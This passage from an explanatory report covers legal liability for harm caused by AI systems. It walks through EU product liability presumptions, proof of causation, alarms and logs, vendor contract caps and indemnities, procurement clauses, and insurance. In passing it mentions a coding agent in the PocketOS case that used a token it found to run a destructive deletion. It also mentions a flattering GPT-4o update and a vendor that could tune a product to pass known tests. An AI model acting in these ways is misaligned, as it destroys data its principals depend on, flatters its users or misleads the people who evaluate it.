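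The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
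- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a court also presumes that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the injured person shows that this is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

The second presumption will have limited use in AI cases at first, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later. The fourth could matter more, but courts will have to decide what "excessively difficult" means. A defendant might argue that an injured person who can afford an expert faces only ordinary difficulty.

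#### The gaps in national law

The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 EU member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there would have to apply existing national law and interpret it, as far as possible, to match the directive. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may count as a new product.

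The directive also does little to help someone sue the buyer. If a hospital ignores a warning from a system that is not defective, the patient has to prove the hospital's negligence under national law. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have allowed courts to order vendors and buyers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and it did so later that year.

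### Proving that the system caused the harm

In civil cases, courts in many countries decide whether an alleged fact is more likely true than not. It can be hard to prove what an AI system said because its outputs vary, and an expert who repeats a question many times may never see a rare dangerous answer. Failure to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot never gave it. Moffatt avoided this problem by keeping a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

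A record of the system's output doesn't prove that a fault caused a mistake, because the system might have made the same mistake without the fault. Suppose an update to an ambulance dispatch system raises the share of heart attacks that it wrongly ranks as minor from 2% to 5%. Of every 1,000 heart attack calls, it now misranks 50, of which it would have misranked 20 anyway. The chance that the update caused any particular mistake is therefore 30/50, or 60%. If the earlier rate had been 3%, the chance would be 20/50, or 40%. For an old rate *p*₀ and a new rate *p*₁, the chance is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁, which exceeds one half only if the rate has more than doubled.

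A strict rule compensates too many callers above that line and too few below it. At 60%, all 50 callers could win full compensation even though the update harmed only 30 of them, while at 40% none could, even though it harmed 20. Compensating each caller in proportion to the probability would match the harm more closely, but courts do this only in limited kinds of case. Evidence about a particular call, such as a log showing that the old version had ranked an identical call correctly, could change the probability for that caller.

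The family of a caller who died would also have to show that a faster ambulance would have saved the caller. If the chance of this was 70%, the chance that the update caused the death would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Courts usually consider each step separately, so the family might still win.

Discrimination claims avoid some of these difficulties because they concern a group. Suppose 1,000 older people apply for jobs, and a screening tool reduces the number who get interviews from 100 to 60. Of the 940 who don't get an interview, only 40, about 4%, miss out because of the tool, so no individual could show that they were probably one of the 40. But the fall from 100 to 60 would be strong evidence that the tool put older applicants at a disadvantage.

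Mobley's side has not yet shown such a difference. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday told the court that the applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also argued that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail at both groups of employers. A better test is whether the gap in failure rates between older and younger applicants is wider where the feature is on.

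The features also do different jobs. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them using different data and each customer chooses how to configure them. If so, evidence that one feature disadvantages older people would not prove that another does. But when Lin provisionally approved the age claim in 2025, she held that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

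### Whether ignoring an alarm shows fault

Once a monitor alerts the buyer or vendor to a danger, doing nothing can be negligent. After 8 February 2023, Air Canada knew that its chatbot gave the wrong refund rule. If it had left the answer in place and misled another passenger in March, that passenger would have had a stronger case than Moffatt.

But many alarms are false, and reasonable care does not require an organisation to treat each one as an emergency. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test that many lawyers still use. Under this test, it is careless to omit a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. Suppose checking a sepsis alert costs $10 of a nurse's time and has a 1% chance of preventing $50,000 of harm. *P* × *L* is then $500, which is more than the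 $10 burden, so ignoring the alert looks careless.

The calculation changes if one nurse receives 60 alerts in a shift and each check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours and leave almost no time for other patients. The nurse may then have acted reasonably by not checking every alert, and the hospital may be at fault for setting the alert threshold too low or employing too few staff. The hospital could defend itself better if it had decided in advance which alerts need an immediate response and could show that staff followed that rule.

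A company that does not monitor its AI system can still be found at fault, because courts ask what a reasonable organisation would have found out. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a useful device. A court could likewise reject a hospital's argument that many other hospitals also fail to check their predictive models. Companies may still have some incentive not to monitor, because an ignored alarm can be used as evidence of fault, and it is easier to produce that alarm than to prove what monitoring would have revealed.

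Under the EU directive, the buyer's carelessness does not reduce what the vendor owes the injured person. If a defective system misranks a call and the ambulance service ignores an alarm about the mistake, the caller can recover full compensation from the vendor. The vendor can then try to recover a share from the ambulance service.

### Whether logs expose the party that keeps them

A log can show that a system worked or played no part in a decision. It can also show that the system gave a dangerous answer and that somebody dismissed an alarm, so lawyers may advise a company to keep as little as possible. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age group. A complete record of who was scored would settle this for each person, for or against Workday.

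A tribunal can also hold missing evidence against the party that should have had it. Air Canada's contractual defence failed because the airline did not produce the part of its tariff that it relied on. It also offered no evidence of the correct bereavement fare. The tribunal inferred that the airline would have produced a different figure if it had one, and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight.

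The EU directive may give an advantage to vendors that keep no logs. A court can presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence "at its disposal", but a vendor that recorded nothing has nothing to withhold. The injured person could then rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult. The AI Act will eventually require logs for high-risk systems, but the advantage may remain for other products.

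In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party. Routine deletion on a fixed schedule is generally acceptable until a party should expect a claim, so a buyer needs a way to suspend the schedule as soon as somebody reports harm.

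Fear of lawsuits should not discourage repairs. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally cannot use a repair made after the accident to prove negligence or a defect. The rule does not exclude evidence that the company received a warning before the accident and did not respond to it.

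## How contracts, procurement rules and insurance divide the risk

A contract can determine whether the vendor or the buyer of a faulty system pays in the end for a patient's injury, though it cannot take away the patient's right to sue the vendor. It also governs losses that fall on the buyer alone, such as a deleted database. Small buyers of large AI models usually accept the vendor's standard terms, which leave most of the risk with the buyer.

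### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide Claude "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate or suit a particular purpose. The buyer must judge whether an output is appropriate and whether a person should review it before use, and must warn its own users to check factual statements independently. That warning may not protect the buyer. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal did not expect a passenger to check a chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's website. A buyer could therefore be liable to its own customers and have no claim against its vendor.

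OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses, where it warrants that the services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". A buyer could rely on this if a documented feature stopped working. But a language model's documentation seldom guarantees an accuracy rate, so wrong answers alone would rarely breach the warranty.

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement both set it at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's replacement agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of it, lists the same limit. The 2025 agreement lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms lift it only for indemnities, though the law in some places may require further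 exceptions. Both vendors also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and Anthropic's exclusions include lost data.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from a claim by an outsider. Both vendors will defend a customer if somebody claims the service infringes their copyright or other intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise for a wrong answer that injures someone. OpenAI's 2025 agreement instead requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to applications the customer has built.

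Suppose a hospital builds a triage chatbot on OpenAI's models, and an injured patient wins $3 million from OpenAI. Under that clause, OpenAI could ask the hospital to reimburse it, and the cap would not apply because the agreement exempts indemnities. The hospital's own claim against OpenAI for the bad answer would normally be limited to a year's fees. OpenAI might not recover everything, though, because some courts refuse to enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence unless the wording is explicit.

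OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf. Customers must also set limits and provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". A customer that left a powerful token where its agent could find it, as PocketOS did, would struggle to blame OpenAI under this clause.

### A $2 million loss under a one-year cap

Suppose a buyer pays $100,000 a year for a system and a fault in it costs the buyer $2 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the buyer can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor, leaving a loss of at least $1.9 million.

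The buyer may recover even less than that. It first has to show that the vendor broke a promise or was negligent, which is hard when the vendor has promised so little. If $1.95 million of the loss is lost profits and data, and the contract excludes both, the buyer can recover only the remaining $50,000. If the buyer pays monthly and suffers the loss after three months, it has paid only $25,000, so its recovery is capped at that amount.

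Vendors have good reason to want a cap, because one fault can reach every customer at once. A vendor with 10,000 customers like this one has revenue of $1 billion a year, but a bad update that cost each customer $2 million would cause $20 billion in losses. Few companies could pay that, and a vendor that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge much more or buy insurance that may not exist.

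But the cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent losses. Suppose a precaution would cost the vendor $5,000 a year per customer and remove a 1% yearly chance of the $2 million loss. It would prevent $20,000 a year in expected losses but reduce the vendor's expected liability by only $1,000. The vendor might still take the precaution to protect its reputation, or because customers would pay extra for it. But customers will pay extra only if they know about the risk, and vendors seldom publish failure rates.

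Buyers with more bargaining power can negotiate a higher cap for particular losses. With a cap of five times the yearly fee, the buyer in the example would bear $1.5 million instead of $1.9 million. It might gain more from narrowing the list of excluded losses, since a higher cap doesn't help with losses the contract excludes.

### Service levels, notice, audit and exit

A service level is a measurable standard that the vendor agrees to meet, with a remedy if it doesn't. It usually covers availability, and the usual remedy is a credit on the next bill. Such a standard does little to protect the buyer from wrong answers. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic's servers were available while some of them inserted stray characters into replies. A buyer could instead ask for a quality standard, such as passing 95% of an agreed regression suite, and the right to return to the previous version if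 the new one fails.

Anthropic's commercial terms contain no service level and no promise to announce changes to a model. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required it to notify customers of an update that "materially reduces" the functionality of the services. The flattering version of GPT-4o might not have qualified, because it could still do everything the old version did. A customer who received such a notice had five business days to decide whether to leave, which is little time to run tests and find a replacement. A customer who left might also have immediately owed the rest of any minimum spending commitment, since the agreement cancelled that debt only when the customer terminated "for cause".

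Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and Anthropic can end the contract with 30 days' notice. It can suspend the service sooner for several reasons, including a material increase in the cost of providing it, and accepts no liability for the consequences. A hospital that depends on the service needs a fallback it can switch to within that time.

Audit rights in standard terms mostly concern security. OpenAI's 2025 agreement entitled customers to one independent audit report a year on the company's security controls, and Anthropic offers similar documents, such as SOC 2 reports. Buyers can use such reports to check whether a vendor protects data, but the reports would not have shown that a sepsis model was missing two-thirds of cases.

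A buyer most needs access to logs after an accident, when it may also want to end the contract. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI would normally delete a customer's content within 30 days of termination, so a departing customer had to export its evidence first. Vendors commonly promise to report breaches of personal data, but an incident notice clause should also cover faults in the system's behaviour. A clause limited to data breaches would not require a vendor to tell a pharmacy that an update was causing dose errors.

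### What public buyers require

Governments buy enough to set some terms of their own. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It requires contracts to let an agency regularly monitor the system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every three or six months. When the agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system meets in use, and the vendor should not have access to it, since a vendor that knew the test cases could tune its product to pass them. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then supervise closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify.

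The memorandum is weaker on vendors' duties. It only encourages agencies to require vendors to monitor their systems, meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also consider asking for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, and to older contracts when an agency renews them. They exclude common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests text.

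The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, went further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when the government buys a large language model or a product that has one as a material feature. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that such products expressly include document and productivity tools. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot use its standard terms to avoid the clause's duties.

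Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes the parts that concern monitoring:

- **New models.** Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- **Harmful changes.** The contractor must give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards.
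- **Testing.** The agency may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as configured for its users.
- **Agents.** The contractor must provide a summary of the intermediate actions that the system records, along with an administrative audit trail.

The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the deadline does nothing to shorten the detection lag.

Thirty days is long enough to rerun a regression suite, where the right answers are already known. Staff checking new cases by hand at 100 a week would finish about 430 in that time, slightly fewer than the 480 needed to distinguish an 8% error rate from a normal 5%. A lender could not compare two models on actual defaults within thirty days.

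The clause also requires less of a contractor that doesn't control the model. If an outside developer retires the model, the contractor only has to tell the customer within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. Zava, who recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure, gives a current example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that waited until the last permitted day to pass this on would still have given its customer more than 50 days' notice. OpenAI's tools for running evaluations were also due to shut down on 30 November, so buyers who relied on them had to rebuild their tests while choosing a new model.

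The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, but even a buyer of its size has accepted a cap on the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs. Will reports that if the government terminates a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for those costs only up to 25% of the affected order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

In the European Union, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contractual clauses for AI in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to its main contract. The high-risk version turns many of the AI Act's requirements into promises to the buyer, which is useful while the Act's rules for high-risk systems remain postponed. The clauses leave liability, payment and intellectual property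 to the main contract, so a public body could adopt all of them and still agree to cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees.

| After purchase | OMB memorandum | GSA clause | EU model clauses, high-risk version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's checks | Contract must allow regular evaluation | Benchmarks on the live system | Right to audit the vendor |
| Vendor's monitoring | Encouraged | Must report harmful changes it identifies | Must manage risks throughout the contract |
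| New versions | Performance standards and rollback encouraged | Trial period of 30 or 15 days | System must go on meeting the agreed requirements |
| Faults | Left to the contract | Notice within 7 days | Vendor must correct the system and inform the buyer |
| Records | No specific rule on logs | Summary of agents' recorded actions | Automatic logs |

These rules give buyers rights they may not have the staff to use, such as the right to run benchmarks. The OMB memorandum also does not specify what level of performance should trigger action. It advises agencies to set criteria for ending the use of a system, but only "where practicable".

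### Insurance

A company left with $1.9 million of losses may hope its insurer will pay. A general liability policy covers injuries and property damage the company causes to others, while a professional liability policy covers mistakes in its services. Many older policies do not mention AI but may still cover AI accidents that the insurer did not consider when setting the price. Insurers call this "silent" cover.

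Some insurers have begun to exclude accidents involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. It could apply to a claim over a chatbot's medical advice, but probably not to one over a credit scorecard. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much wider exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies, which applies to almost any actual or alleged use of AI. It could defeat a claim in which AI played only a small part, such as one over a consultant's report that a chatbot helped to edit.

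Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI models, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when a system performs worse than expected. A buyer might be able to claim if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A buyer that never recorded the system's initial performance would find it hard to claim.

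If the buyer in the earlier example had insurance with a $1 million limit, its share of the loss would fall from $1.9 million to $900,000. If the policy excluded losses caused by AI, the buyer would bear the full $1.9 million. The buyer also needs to check whose losses the policy covers, because insurance for claims by injured customers would not pay to rebuild the buyer's own database.

Insurers find AI difficult to price because one fault can affect many customers at once, which is also why vendors want caps on their liability. Car insurance works because most accidents are independent, so the number each year is fairly predictable. If 10,000 policyholders rely on one model, a bad update could produce 10,000 claims in a week. An insurer can limit this risk by refusing to cover too many customers of the same vendor, but it has to know which models its policyholders use, and many policyholders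 may not know themselves.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

One way to allocate a loss is to assign it to the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The case for making vendors pay is that they know how the model works, can see patterns across customers and can repair a fault for everyone. But buyers choose what to use the system for, decide what it may do and see the consequences. Vendors can also argue that customers accepted the contract in return for a lower price. This argument is strong if both sides bargained with full information, because they would have assigned each risk to whoever could manage it more cheaply. A small company that clicks "I agree" has not bargained,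 so standard terms are weak evidence that buyers are better placed to prevent the harm.

The dispute also arose over the GSA clause, which passes some duties down to subcontractors. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause moved in that direction by tying these duties to subcontractors that handle government data. This makes sense for leaks, because a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it, but less sense for wrong answers, because the developer may be the only company able to correct the model.

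The vendor can usually prevent a bad update at a lower cost than its customers can. Suppose an extra test would cost the vendor $50,000, while each of 1,000 buyers could run an equivalent one for $2,000. The buyers would spend $2 million in total to learn the same thing, and only the vendor could then withdraw the update. But the vendor may not think to test a task that matters to one customer, such as a pharmacy's dose conversions. A reasonable contract could make the vendor pay for the resulting losses if it changed the model without notice or a trial period, and make the pharmacy pay if it had 30 days to test the conversions and didn't.

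When a system fails because local conditions differ from the vendor's, the buyer is often better placed to catch the problem. A hospital can compare the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes before staff rely on the model. But the hospital can do this properly only if the vendor explains how it measured accuracy. The buyers of Epic's first sepsis model needed to know that the advertised figures depended on billing codes, and Epic could easily have told them. A vendor that withholds or misdescribes such facts should bear the resulting loss.

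If each of 500 small hospitals had to hire a specialist for $30,000 to check a model, the total would be $15 million. If the vendor instead built a checking tool into its records software for $1 million, and each hospital ran it for $5,000, the total would be $3.5 million. The cheaper option would require the vendor to build the tool and the hospitals to run it, so it would be unfair to blame a hospital for skipping a check that was expensive only because the vendor hadn't built the tool.

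When an agent has too many permissions, the buyer can often prevent harm in minutes by deleting an old token or keeping it out of the agent's reach. The buyer also knows which data it must not lose. This supports OpenAI's rule that customers are responsible for the access they give. However, a precaution that is cheap for each buyer can be expensive in total. If 100,000 customers of a cloud host each spend $10 worth of staff time checking their tokens, the total is $1 million, and some will still miss one. The host might need to spend only $100,000 in total to give every customer 48 hours to undo a deletion.

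In the PocketOS case, the host could therefore probably have prevented permanent loss at the lowest cost, and PocketOS could probably have kept the agent from accessing the token at the lowest cost. Cursor could have blocked the command, and Anthropic could have made the model less likely to attempt it, though neither could have been sure of succeeding. Putting the whole loss on any one of them would give the others less reason to take care. Dividing it is better in principle, but PocketOS had a separate contract with each supplier, and a liability cap in each could leave PocketOS with most of the loss even if a court found all of them partly at fault.
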